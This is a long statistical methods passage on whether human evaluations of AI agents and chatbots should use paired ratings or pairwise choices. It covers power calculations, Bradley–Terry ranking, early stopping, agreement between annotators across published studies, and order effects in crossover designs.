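A team can ask people which agent they prefer and also whether it was "slightly better" or "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected human judgments of AI responses, used three levels in each direction. Its instructions define "slightly better" as a difference that is minor or a matter of personal taste, and "better" as one response being clearly superior. Definitions like these help people use the labels consistently.

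The benefit of asking how strong a preference is depends on whether people's answers reflect how strongly they feel it. In Thurstone's model, suppose people say "much better" when the difference they feel exceeds one standard deviation of the comparison noise, as about a third of them will. The team scores "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, makes the score negative if the person prefers A, and tests whether the average score is zero. It would need about 145 people to detect the difference in the running example, compared with about 200 if people only chose A or B. If it scored "much better" as 2, it would need about 150.

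Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove an apparently opposite result in *When Less Is More*. In their model, reducing graded answers to plain choices ranks items more accurately than averaging the grades, once there are enough judgments. Averaging keeps the stated strengths of preference, which add only noise in this model.

This follows from the model's assumption that the gap between two items affects which one people prefer but not how strongly they say they prefer it. Under this assumption, people who compare a superb agent with a terrible one would say "much better" no more often than people who compare two near-identical ones. If half of people said "much better" regardless of the gap, scoring the answers 1 and 2 would increase the number of people needed by about 11%. Xu and colleagues support their model with data from basketball results, film ratings and automated ratings of AI responses,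 in which large differences are rarer than small ones. But we would expect the same pattern if stated strength did depend on the gap.

The limited evidence from people who judge language models suggests that stated preference strength is informative. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked annotators to state, as an amount of money, how strongly they preferred one response to another, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Training on the amounts reduced the mean squared error in estimated preference strength by 56% compared with training on choices alone. The gain may be smaller for a team that only wants to know which agent people prefer, not how strongly.

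A team that asks a graded question can still analyze the answers as plain choices by ignoring the strength of preference. It should decide before seeing the data which analysis is the main one.

### More than two agents, and stopping early

With more than two agents, the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses, combines all the choices into one ranking. From the agents' strengths, it predicts:

probability that B beats A = strength of B / (strength of A + strength of B)

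If A has a strength of 1 and wins 40% of its comparisons with B, then B has a strength of 1.5. If C beats B 60% of the time, C has a strength of 2.25 and should beat A 2.25/3.25 = 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A leaderboard can use this method to rank models that have rarely been compared directly. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Google's two leading models were seven points apart in November 2026, which implies that the higher-rated one wins 51% of their direct comparisons. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 19,000 direct votes.

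The model assumes that one consistent order exists. If people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, no set of strengths can reproduce the results. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting the model anyway can distort the ranking. This problem can't arise with only two agents, and the model then adds nothing to the binomial test.

Teams that collect votes gradually may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Running an ordinary binomial test after every few votes and stopping at the first p below 0.05 produces too many false positives, because each test is another chance for one to occur. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows continuous checking.

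The method resembles a series of bets. Someone who suspects that B is better starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each vote. If the stakes are set for a 60% preference for B, each vote for B multiplies the money by 1.2 and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.8. If people have no preference, the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. A study can therefore run one set of bets on B and another on A, declare a preference when either reaches 40 units, and keep its false positive rate at or below 5%. After 36 votes for B and 24 for A, the bets on B would have grown to only 3.3 units. If 60% of people really prefer B, those bets take a little over 180 votes on average to reach 40 units, though a given study could take much longer.

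Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ranked several models with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. They saved votes by stopping early, choosing which models to compare, and favouring prompts on which a language model predicted that people would have clear preferences. They used a weighting step to correct for the uneven choice of prompts. Lee had argued that when the difference between two models is spread evenly across prompts, no way of distributing votes among the prompts helps much. The two results are compatible because Lee, testing on Arena data, sorted prompts only into broad types, such as by language, while the later method makes a prediction for each prompt. In a user study where each person has long conversations about their own concerns, there are no prompts to select, so only early stopping would help.

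### When one choice is worth more than two ratings

Ratings have the clearest advantage over choices when each person's choice records only the sign of the difference between their two unrounded ratings. In the running example, d_z is 0.25. If the differences are normally distributed, the share who choose B is Φ(0.25), or 59.9%, which is 0.099 above one half. Detecting that margin with 80% power takes about 200 people, compared with 128 for the paired t-test.

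The ratio is nearly the same for any small difference. Close to zero, the curve Φ rises with a slope of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the margin is approximately 0.40 × d_z. Substituting this into the formula for choices gives:

n for choices = (7.85/4) / (d_z²/2π) = (π/2) × 7.85/d_z²

Apart from the small correction of 2 people, the t-test needs 7.85/d_z² people, so choices need π/2, or 1.57, times as many. This is an efficiency of 2/π, meaning that 100 choices give about the same statistical power as 64 pairs of ratings.

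The assumption of a bell curve matters here because a few extreme ratings raise the standard deviation of the differences but barely change their signs. In an earlier example, one person who gave A a 7 and B a 1 cut t from 1.94 to 1.07, but that person would change at most one choice out of sixty.

The calculation also assumes that people choose by subtracting one rating from the other. If they compare agents more precisely than they rate them, the noise in their choices will be lower. In Thurstone's model, the number of choices needed for a small difference is proportional to the square of the comparison noise. Choices therefore need fewer people than ratings when:

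comparison noise < √(2/π) × SD of rating differences

The square root is 0.80. The rating differences in the running example have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the break-even comparison noise is about 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 points. The table assumes a true difference of 0.3 points throughout.

| Comparison noise | Compared with ratings | Share who choose B | People for 80% power | Power with 60 people |
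|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 69% | 54 | 80% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 62% | 130 | 38% |
| 1.20 | 100% | 60% | 201 | 25% |
| 1.80 | 150% | 57% | 447 | 12% |

With half the noise, a study using paired choices needs 54 people instead of 128. At the break-even point, the t-test still has more power in a study of 60 people (48% against 38%), because the exact binomial test is so conservative at that size.

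### How low the noise in choices can go

Even people who compare agents perfectly will not all choose the same one, because their tastes differ. This limits how much a study can gain by switching from ratings to choices. In the previous section's example, the single rating had a reliability of 0.60 and the two agents' ratings correlated at 0.5. The reliability of the difference between them is then (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. So 20% of the variance in the differences reflects real variation in how much people prefer B, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If people chose without error, their preferences would still vary by that much, so 71% would choose B and the study would need 44 people.

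That is far fewer than 128, but a four-item questionnaire needed only 53, so a team with unreliable ratings can get most of the benefit of perfect choices by asking more questions. Choices can't beat ratings if the reliability of the difference is above about 0.64, because variation in taste alone would then put the comparison noise above the break-even point.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how accurately the qualities of many items can be estimated from scores of single items or from comparisons between pairs. They proved that with both formats, the best achievable squared error is proportional to the number of items and inversely proportional to the number of judgments. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in a single score relative to the noise in a single comparison, and on the range of the qualities, but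 not on the number of judgments.

Their bounds do not determine the exact break-even point. The 80% figure above applies to a narrower problem, in which each person rates both agents and the team tests which is better. The 2015 paper models each score as a separate measurement, so differences in how generously people rate do not cancel out.

The same paper reports again on the seven experiments described earlier, but some of the figures differ. The error rate for estimating city distances one at a time is 20% instead of 46%. For product taglines, comparing has a slightly higher error rate than scoring, at 44% versus 42%. Comparing still produces fewer errors in the other six tasks, but its overall advantage is smaller than the 2014 figures suggested.

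Assuming that every pair in a task differs by the same amount, Thurstone's model can turn these error rates into rough estimates of relative noise. Error rates of 6% for comparing circles and 17% for scoring them imply that comparisons were about 61% as noisy as score differences. The corresponding figures are 66% for piano notes, 80% for misspelled words, 85% for ages and 88% for city distances. Only the two perceptual tasks, circles and piano notes, are clearly below the break-even point, and they have little in common with judging which chatbot was more helpful.

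Two other studies support comparisons in general, but neither establishes whether they beat ratings when there are only two agents. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows mathematically that comparisons can produce a fine-grained ranking from fewer answers than ratings can, even when nobody makes errors. Ratings need more answers because items in the same rating category look identical, and locating the boundary between categories takes many answers. This problem matters less when sixty people rate two agents, because their impressions fall at different points between the boundaries.

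*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compared the formats by having five experts judge 50 paintings in each category. Pairwise choices gave more consistent rankings, and their advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. However, the rankings had arbitrary units that couldn't be compared between categories. Similarly, the team can't tell from a 60% share for B whether people found both agents excellent or both poor, but mean ratings of 5.0 and 5.3 give some idea.

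### Adding time to the comparison

Counting people is a fair way to compare formats only if each person costs the same in both. When answers take different amounts of time, the break-even point becomes:

comparison noise / SD of rating differences = √((2/π) × time for two ratings / time for one choice)

Both times include the experience that people are judging. Suppose someone reads two short responses in 30 seconds, then spends 5 seconds choosing or 15 seconds rating both. The totals are 35 and 45 seconds, and the break-even point rises from 0.80 to 0.90. For two 20-minute conversations, saving the same ten seconds makes no practical difference. The study would then take about 134 hours of participants' time with 200 people making choices, or 86 hours with 128 people giving ratings.

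The case for paired choices is stronger in large annotation projects than in user studies, because someone who judges hundreds of short responses can give noticeably more choices than pairs of ratings in an hour. However, several answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. In a user study with two long conversations, it makes sense to ask for both a choice and ratings afterward, and to decide in advance which is the main outcome.

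### Estimating both kinds of noise in a pilot

If each person in a pilot both rates and chooses, the team can estimate the relative noise without knowing the units of the scale. Ratings give d_z, which is the difference divided by the noise in rating differences. Choices give the same difference divided by the comparison noise, which is the value x for which Φ(x) equals the preference share. Therefore:

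comparison noise / SD of rating differences = d_z / x

In the running example, x is 0.253 for a share of 60%, so the ratio is 0.25/0.253, or about 1. This estimate is almost useless because the confidence interval for the share includes 50%, where x is zero and the ratio is infinite.

A pilot works better with agents that differ clearly, such as the team's current agent and a weakened version of it. Suppose forty people take part, d_z is 1.0, and 36 of them (90%) choose the better agent. Then x is 1.28 and the ratio is 0.78, close to break-even. But the interval for the share runs from 77% to 96%, so the ratio could be between 0.57 and 1.36, even before allowing for error in d_z. Two hundred people would narrow the range to roughly 0.6 to 1.0, but that is still too wide to decide a close case, and the pilot would be larger than many main studies.

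The ratio may also differ between the pilot and the main study. Nearly everyone will dislike a deliberately weakened agent, but people may disagree about two good agents with different styles. Variation in taste would then make up more of the noise in both formats and bring the ratio closer to 1. Earlier studies that collected both ratings and choices for similar agents are a better source for the ratio, if they report the preference share and either d_z or enough figures to calculate it.

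## Experiments that used both formats on the same language models

Calculation alone can't show whether a study of choices needs fewer people than a study of ratings, because that depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Several teams have collected both kinds of answer about the same systems or texts, but they measured different outcomes. Some measured agreement, which is how often different people, or the same person at different times, give the same answer. Others measured sensitivity, which is how clearly the answers separate two systems, or compared the time and money each format takes. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so higher agreement between judges doesn't mean that a study will need fewer participants.

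### Five methods with early chatbots

In 2022, Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods using versions of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but anyone comparing the two formats now will face the same difficulties.

The main model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The experiment compared it with three others: the same model without its minimum response length, which gave shorter replies; a model with only 90 million parameters; and a model as large as the main one that lacked the final training on conversations, called fine-tuning.

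For the ratings, paid online workers chatted with one model at a time. They judged each reply as they went and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. For the paired preferences, turn-by-turn choices took place during a live conversation, and whole-conversation choices compared two finished transcripts, as in *ACUTE-EVAL*. In some transcripts a person talked to the chatbot, and in others the chatbot talked to itself.

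The table shows how often the main model won on the question about preference.

| Method | Opponent with shorter replies | Smaller opponent | Opponent without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between whole conversations with a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between whole conversations of each chatbot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Choice at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |
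| Rating at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |

The percentages for ratings and choices are not directly comparable. Each choice comes from one person who has seen both models. To get a win rate from the ratings, Smith and colleagues drew random pairs of ratings, one for each model, and counted how often the main model's rating was higher. This method ignores which worker gave which rating, so it doesn't remove differences in how workers use the rating scale.

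If the same people had rated both models, and their ratings had been normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the win rates for whole-conversation ratings would have risen from 58%, 60% and 71% to about 61%, 64% and 78%. Ratings would then have given clearly higher win rates than whole-conversation choices against the smaller model and the model without fine-tuning. But pairing probably doesn't explain the gap for response length, because the correlation would have to be above 0.9 to raise the win rate from 58% to 77%.

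The 93% for turn-by-turn choices is the share of conversations in which the main model won more turns than its opponent, excluding the first turn. Counted individually, the main model won 82% of those turns, or 80% with the first turn included. If the choices were independent, a model that won 82% of them would win a majority of five in about 96% of conversations. So most of the rise from 82% to 93% comes from combining five choices into one result.

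Smith and colleagues dropped the first turn, which was mostly greetings, because the main model did better without it. They went back to counting single choices when they estimated how much working time each method needs to reach significance, because one result per conversation left too little data.

Even 82% is well above the 70% and 71% from the whole-conversation methods. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone who is in the middle of a conversation and sees a better reply alongside. Someone who only reads the transcript, or who has nothing to compare the replies with, may be more forgiving.

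### More sensitive, or sensitive to the wrong thing?

Whole-conversation choices had their largest advantage when the two models differed only in response length. We would expect this if people notice length mainly when they see two responses together. The reasons workers gave for their turn-by-turn choices fit this explanation. They typically used words such as "detailed" and "longer" when they chose the main model, and "simple", "short" and "direct" when they chose its opponent.

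Choices did not necessarily measure quality more accurately. Smith and colleagues expected the main model to be better and considered a method better if it gave that model a higher win rate. That is reasonable if longer replies make for better conversations. But if people who talk to only one chatbot hardly notice the length of its replies, 58% may be closer to what users would experience, and 77% may exaggerate the difference.

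The other two comparisons, against the smaller opponent and the one without fine-tuning, are less favourable to whole-conversation choices. Workers judged which chatbot they preferred, which seemed more human and which seemed more interesting. On all three questions, ratings gave the main model a higher win rate than whole-conversation choices did, even without pairing. The gap was widest on the question of which seemed more human, where the main model's win rate against the opponent without fine-tuning was 73% with ratings and 54% with whole-conversation choices.

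Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each model received about 68 whole-conversation ratings, so a win rate calculated from them is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish 60% from 56% or 71% from 70%, though the gap between 58% and 77% is probably real. The six results in favour of ratings are also not independent, because each worker who rated a conversation answered all three questions about it.

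Another difficulty is that the people who gave ratings had taken part in the conversations, while the people who made whole-conversation choices had only read them. Any difference between the ratings and the choices could come from the role instead of the format.

*ACUTE-EVAL* claimed in 2019 that comparing transcripts reveals subtle but significant differences between chatbots that ratings of whole conversations cannot detect. The later results don't support this as a general rule. *ACUTE-EVAL* also tried several wordings for its questions and kept the ones that produced the most agreement, so it tested a tuned version of the choice format.

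Smith and colleagues conclude that no method was best for all three comparisons. Their estimates of working time roughly followed the win rates. But they compared the ratings with a t-test for independent groups, which is usually less sensitive than a paired test.

### Agreement between judges

Four other teams measured agreement, using newer chatbot responses, translations or summaries.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two people judging each pair. Each person judged the same responses in both formats, at different times and in a different order. They rated single responses from 1 to 5. For each pair, they said which response was better, if either, and whether it was a little or much better.

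In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English machine translations on a five-point scale. Fourteen other people chose between the same translations in pairs.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge translations in three formats. The same three people judged each translation in every format. In the first, they marked the errors in one translation at a time, and a formula, rather than the translators, turned the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they said whether one of two translations was better or much better than the other, or whether the two were about the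 same.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, asked online workers about the coherence and repetitiveness of news summaries. Workers either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked five summaries of the same article, with no ties allowed. Each of the four combinations of quality and format had 60 workers.

The table gives weighted kappa for Dsouza and Kovatchev and Krippendorff's alpha for the others. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

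| Study | Material | Same judges in both formats | Ratings or error scores | Choices or rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | Yes | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | German–English translations | No | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese–English translations | Yes | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | English–German translations | Yes | 0.23 | 0.24 |
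| Steen and Markert | Coherence of summaries | Separate studies | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Steen and Markert | Repetition in summaries | Separate studies | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The two figures in the first row measure different kinds of agreement, so the higher figure for ratings doesn't necessarily favour them. The 0.48 measures agreement about all 1,440 responses, including good and bad answers to unrelated requests. The 0.43 measures agreement about the difference between two answers to the same request, which is often harder to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev also converted each person's two ratings into a preference for the higher-rated response. Agreement on these preferences was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices.

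Song and colleagues' figures already use this kind of conversion. So in the two studies where the same people used both formats and the researchers compared preferences with preferences, direct choices were ahead by about 0.02 or less, which is too little to matter in practice.

### Why the format sometimes changes agreement

Song and colleagues report that judging translations side by side raised agreement, most clearly when translators marked errors rather than chose between the translations. Agreement when marking errors side by side was 0.25 for Chinese–English and 0.36 for English–German. Translators were also more consistent in this format. When both Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way 68% of the time if they saw the translations together and 27% of the time if they saw them separately. For English–German, the figures were 79% and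 45%.

This suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to choices comes from seeing both options, and that ratings could have the same benefit if people saw both options while rating. However, Song and colleagues collected the single-translation judgments in 2023 and the others in 2024, so some of the improvement may come from the translators' extra experience.

Steen and Markert's results have a simpler explanation. The summaries differed noticeably in coherence, and ranking them gave much higher agreement than rating them. But most of the summaries contained little or no repetition, and workers gave the majority the top score of 7. Workers who had to rank five such summaries without ties could only put them in an arbitrary order. Giving many items the top score is usually a weakness of ratings, but here it let workers report that the summaries were equally good on repetition. For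 the same reason, a choice between two agents should include a "no preference" option.

Differences in how people use the scale also lower the agreement between their ratings. When Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average and dividing by that student's standard deviation, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.28, above the 0.24 for choices. When everyone rates both agents, a paired analysis already removes much of this variation, so low agreement between raw ratings is a poor reason to avoid ratings.

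Annotators can also disagree about single texts and still produce a reliable overall result. Steen and Markert repeatedly split their data into halves that shared neither workers nor articles, and checked whether the summarisation systems' average scores matched. For coherence ratings, the scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96, although agreement about individual summaries was only 0.22. For coherence rankings, that agreement was twice as high, but the correlation between halves was only slightly higher, at 0.98, because both formats averaged over hundreds of judgments.

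In a user study, moreover, some disagreement reflects differences in taste, not error.

### Do people contradict themselves?

Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each person's answers in the two formats. In 60% of cases, a person's two ratings implied the same answer as their direct choice, counting "no preference" as an answer. In 28%, one format produced a preference and the other didn't. In the remaining 12%, the person rated one response higher and chose the other. The weighted kappa was 0.50, or 0.54 when they accounted for the strength of the preference.

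Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. Their data can't establish this, because nobody answered the same question twice in the same format. People may have contradicted themselves because they were unsure or had changed their minds.

Kreutzer and colleagues asked people to judge some translations twice in the same format. Agreement between a person's first and second answers was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices, and the difference between the formats was not significant (p = 0.16). These figures come from a different task and use a different statistic, but they suggest that people can contradict themselves about as often when the format stays the same as when it changes.

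The same problem also affects Dsouza and Kovatchev's conclusion that difficulty depends more on the format than on the responses. They base this on the fact that the pairs that divided people most in one format were mostly not the ones that divided them most in the other. But with only two judges per pair, a strong disagreement may just mean that one judge misread something, and we wouldn't expect that to happen again with the same pair.

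Automated judges are a different case. In *MENLO* (2025), language models graded responses more accurately when they saw two together than when they saw one at a time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two models the same comparisons 50 times each. On average, the models went against their own majority choice in 13.6% of trials, though the scores they gave the two responses barely differed.

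### Time, cost and the estimate of 32 people against 299

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues estimate that a comparison of four language models would need 32 people if participants rated texts from 1 to 5, and 299 if they made A/B choices. At €12 an hour, the ratings would cost €169 and the choices €3,673.

These estimates come from only twenty people, five for each of four methods. An effect size from five people is almost useless for planning. For example, if five people's paired ratings gave a d_z of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.4. Popp and colleagues say that the sample is too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

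It is also unclear how they calculated the numbers, because they refer to an effect size calculation but don't give the effect sizes, the statistical tests or the target power. The ratio of 299 to 32 is more than nine, compared with the theoretical ratio of about 1.6 in the previous section, so the calculations for the two formats probably used different tests or definitions of an effect.

Participants took 61 minutes on average to choose and 26 minutes to rate, because choosing involved more questions. Rating eight texts on ten questions each required 80 ratings, but eight texts form 28 pairs, so comparing them on the same number of questions required 280 choices. Each choice took about 13 seconds and each rating about 20. With only two agents, one choice would have replaced two ratings, so choosing would have been faster.

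Despite the small sample, the two formats ranked the eight texts in the same order, except that the bottom two changed places. This was an easy test, since the researchers had deliberately included each model's worst output, and one of these consisted only of the letters A to E.

Song and colleagues found that choosing between two translations took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors one translation at a time, while marking errors side by side took about 20% more. But marking and classifying every error is much more work than choosing a number from 1 to 7, so a team that uses ordinary ratings shouldn't expect to save nearly as much time by switching to choices.

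Their results also allow a rough comparison of sensitivity. They tested ten pairs of translation systems, chosen because the systems in each pair scored similarly on an automatic measure of quality. Choices showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level for eight pairs, and each of the two error-marking methods did for six. This is some evidence that simple choices can be at least as sensitive as a much more laborious method. However, nobody knows which systems were truly better, so the extra significant results aren't necessarily correct. Song and colleagues caution that choices produced more ties, which may hide small differences. For one English–German pair, choices also ranked the systems in the opposite order from both error-marking methods, though the difference in choices wasn't significant.

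Steen and Markert found that, for the same working time, ranking gave more reliable results for coherence and rating gave more reliable results for repetition. With more annotation, ranking became as reliable as rating for repetition, because ranking took workers less time overall.

People don't seem to find choosing much easier than rating. Kreutzer and colleagues asked their students how easy the task had been, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), and the average was 5.7 for choosing and 4.8 for rating. Students who rated translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and students who chose struggled to choose between two similar or equally bad translations.

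### Paired ratings and paired choices from the same people

In these experiments, the two formats usually agreed about which system was better when the difference was large, and neither format was consistently more reliable or more sensitive. But most of the experiments did not include the comparison that a team like the one in the running example needs, in which the same users rate both agents and choose between them, and the researchers analyse the ratings as pairs.

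Smith and colleagues used unpaired ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues and Popp and colleagues gave the two formats to different people. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people use both, but didn't compare two particular agents, so there was no overall winner to detect with either format. Song and colleagues came closer, but their translators marked errors instead of giving ratings, and no one in the study was a user of the systems.

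*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) includes both formats, but in separate studies. In one, three annotators rated both responses in each of 50 pairs, with the two responses in view. The other collected preferences on 30 pairs, with one annotator for each pair. If the two formats disagreed, the reason could be the format, the annotators or the stories.

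When the same people have used both formats, researchers can compare them by dividing each effect by its standard error, then squaring the ratio of the ratings result to the choices result. In the running example, the division gives 1.94 for the ratings and (36 − 24)/√60 = 1.55 for the choices. The square of 1.94/1.55 is about 1.6, which matches the theoretical ratio, so a study using choices would need about 1.6 times as many people to give equally strong evidence. A ratio below 1 would mean that choices were the more efficient format.

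Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, ran a similar experiment with animated characters instead of language models. One hundred people watched pairs of videos and judged how human-like a speaking character's gestures were. In one format, they rated both videos from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the more human-like video or said that the two were equal. Each person saw ten pairs in each format, and the researchers varied which format came first.

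For some people, the second video in each pair came from a much worse system than the first, and for others it came from a slightly worse one. In both formats, the better system's lead was larger when the other system was much worse. Based on the published confidence intervals, this difference in the lead was about 5.0 standard errors from zero for the ratings and 3.4 for the choices. The squared ratio is about 2.2, so ratings were the more efficient format here. This estimate is rough, comes from a single experiment, and concerns how much a lead changed rather than whether there was one.

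Choices nevertheless had higher agreement. Wolfert and colleagues calculated that the average over twelve people had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. Their measure counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently harsher than another, but this doesn't affect a comparison of each person's two ratings. Selecting a format by agreement alone would have favored choices, even though ratings detected the difference more clearly.

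Choosing also took less time than rating, 25 seconds per pair compared with 31. The layout may explain part of the difference, since people could play both videos at once only when choosing. Accounting for these times raises the break-even comparison noise only from 80% to 89% of the standard deviation of rating differences.

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected both ratings and preferences for the same four chatbots. They recruited 46 undergraduates to talk to the chatbots in pairs of conversations, each at least 30 turns long. After each conversation, students rated it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency, relevance and overall quality. After each pair, they said which conversation was better on the same qualities, with ties allowed. The study produced 400 conversations, or 200 pairs.

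Finch and colleagues wanted to compare methods for outside judges, so the annotators who tested both formats had only read the conversations. They conclude that a third approach, in which annotators mark whether each reply shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, measures specific qualities better than either ratings or choices.

The students' answers appear in a follow-up by Finch, Finch and Choi (2023). *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* compares the 46 students with 32 online workers, 8 other students and 3 chatbot developers to test whether results depend on who does the judging. For each group, it calculates an effect size for the difference between each pair of chatbots. These effect sizes varied less from group to group for ratings than for choices. When the developers were left out, the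 effect sizes for ratings rarely differed between groups by more than 0.2.

This is evidence that ratings are more stable when the judges change, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the effect sizes are on different scales. Those for ratings are Cohen's d, while those for choices are Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. In the running example, d is 0.25 for the ratings, and h is 0.40 for 60% against 40%, so a gap of 0.2 in d isn't equivalent to a gap of 0.2 in h. The conversion is different again when four chatbots compete.

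The data from the 46 students are public, so an analyst could use them to compare paired ratings with paired choices directly. The four chatbots form six pairings, each with only about 33 pairs of conversations, which is too few for a precise answer about any one pairing. Combining all six would give a better estimate, as long as the analysis accounted for each student contributing about four pairs on average.

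## Order effects, repeated judgments and shared tasks

In the running example, half of the sixty people talk to agent A first and half talk to agent B first. The tests in earlier sections did not account for this order or for what people asked the agents to do, and they treated every choice as coming from a different person. Order can shift the estimated difference between two agents, and repeated judgments and shared tasks can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

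### What the second conversation adds

By the second conversation, people have learned how to phrase a request and how long to wait for a reply, so the conversation may go better whichever agent they use. They may also be tired or bored, which has the opposite effect. Some people also have a position bias, which means they tend to choose the agent they tried last, perhaps because they remember it better, or the one they tried first.

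Other effects depend on which agent came first. If agent A was slow, agent B will seem quick by contrast. An agent that asks good clarifying questions may teach people to give more detail, which helps the agent they use next. Medical statisticians call this carry-over. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines carry-over as the lingering effect of the previous treatment on the response to the current one.

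Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, mention this as a drawback of showing people both conditions. Someone who has talked to a curt agent and then a friendly one can easily work out what the study is about, and may try to help by preferring the friendly one. Hiding the agents' names doesn't prevent this, and neither does balancing the order, because participants who guess the aim would favour the same agent in either order.

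### What a balanced order cancels

The table shows two ways in which order could affect the mean ratings in the running example. In the first, people rate whichever agent comes second 0.2 points lower than they would have rated it first. In the second, this drop still occurs, but talking to B first lowers A's rating by a further 0.4 points, because A is disappointing after B.

| | Mean rating of A | Mean rating of B | B minus A |
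|---|---|---|---|
| Constant order effect, A first | 5.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Constant order effect, B first | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **5.3** | **0.3** |
| With carry-over from B, A first | 5.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| With carry-over from B, B first | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **5.3** | **0.5** |

People who rate an agent first give A 5.1 and B 5.4, so the difference without any influence from the other agent is 0.3. The constant order effect cancels in the average, like the drift in ratings described earlier. The carry-over affects only one group, so the average is wrong by half its size. In general:

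estimated difference = true difference + (effect of A on B's later rating − effect of B on A's later rating) / 2

Here the error is (0 + 0.4)/2, or 0.2 points.

Contrast doesn't cancel even when it is equally strong in both directions. If having tried A raises B's rating by 0.15 and having tried B lowers A's by 0.15, the estimated difference is 0.45 instead of 0.3. That estimate is too high if the question is how differently people would rate the agents when each person uses only one, but users who switch from A to B will experience the contrast too.

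With more than two agents, each agent should appear equally often in each position and should also come immediately before every other agent equally often. For four agents, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB meet both conditions, so a team can assign a quarter of its participants to each.

### Adjusting ratings and choices for order

The order-adjusted t-test for ratings needs only a small change to the paired t-test. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, set out the calculation:

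1. Subtract each person's rating of A from their rating of B, as before.
2. Average these differences separately for people who tried A first and people who tried B first.
3. Take the simple average of the two group means.
4. Calculate the standard error from the spread of the differences within each group, and divide the result of step 3 by it.

With the constant order effect above, the group means are 0.1 and 0.5 and their average is 0.3. The standard error is 0.154 points instead of 0.155, so t is 1.95 instead of 1.94, and p is still about 0.06. The adjustment matters more when the order effect is large. If people rated the second agent 0.8 points lower and the overall spread of the differences stayed the same, t would be 2.59 and p would be about 0.01. The ordinary paired t-test would still give 0.06, because it treats the gap between the two groups as noise.

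The adjustment also helps when the groups are unequal. If 35 people tried A first and 25 tried B first, the ordinary mean difference would be 0.27, while the order-adjusted estimate would remain 0.3. *Chapter 12 Crossover trials*, part of an online textbook, advises against the ordinary paired t-test for this design. With 60 people in balanced groups and a small order effect, either test is adequate, but the adjusted version has almost no downside.

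For choices, the usual method in medical trials is the Mainland–Gart test. It asks whether people in the two order groups were equally likely to choose whichever agent they tried first. If the agents are equally good, any position bias should be the same in both groups. Suppose that 15 of the 30 people who tried A first chose A, and 21 of the 30 who tried B first chose B. The shares who chose their first agent are then 50% and 70%, and a chi-square test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.11. The corresponding test on the 36 to 24 split, without adjusting for order, gives 0.12. (The exact binomial test gave 0.15 because it is more conservative.)

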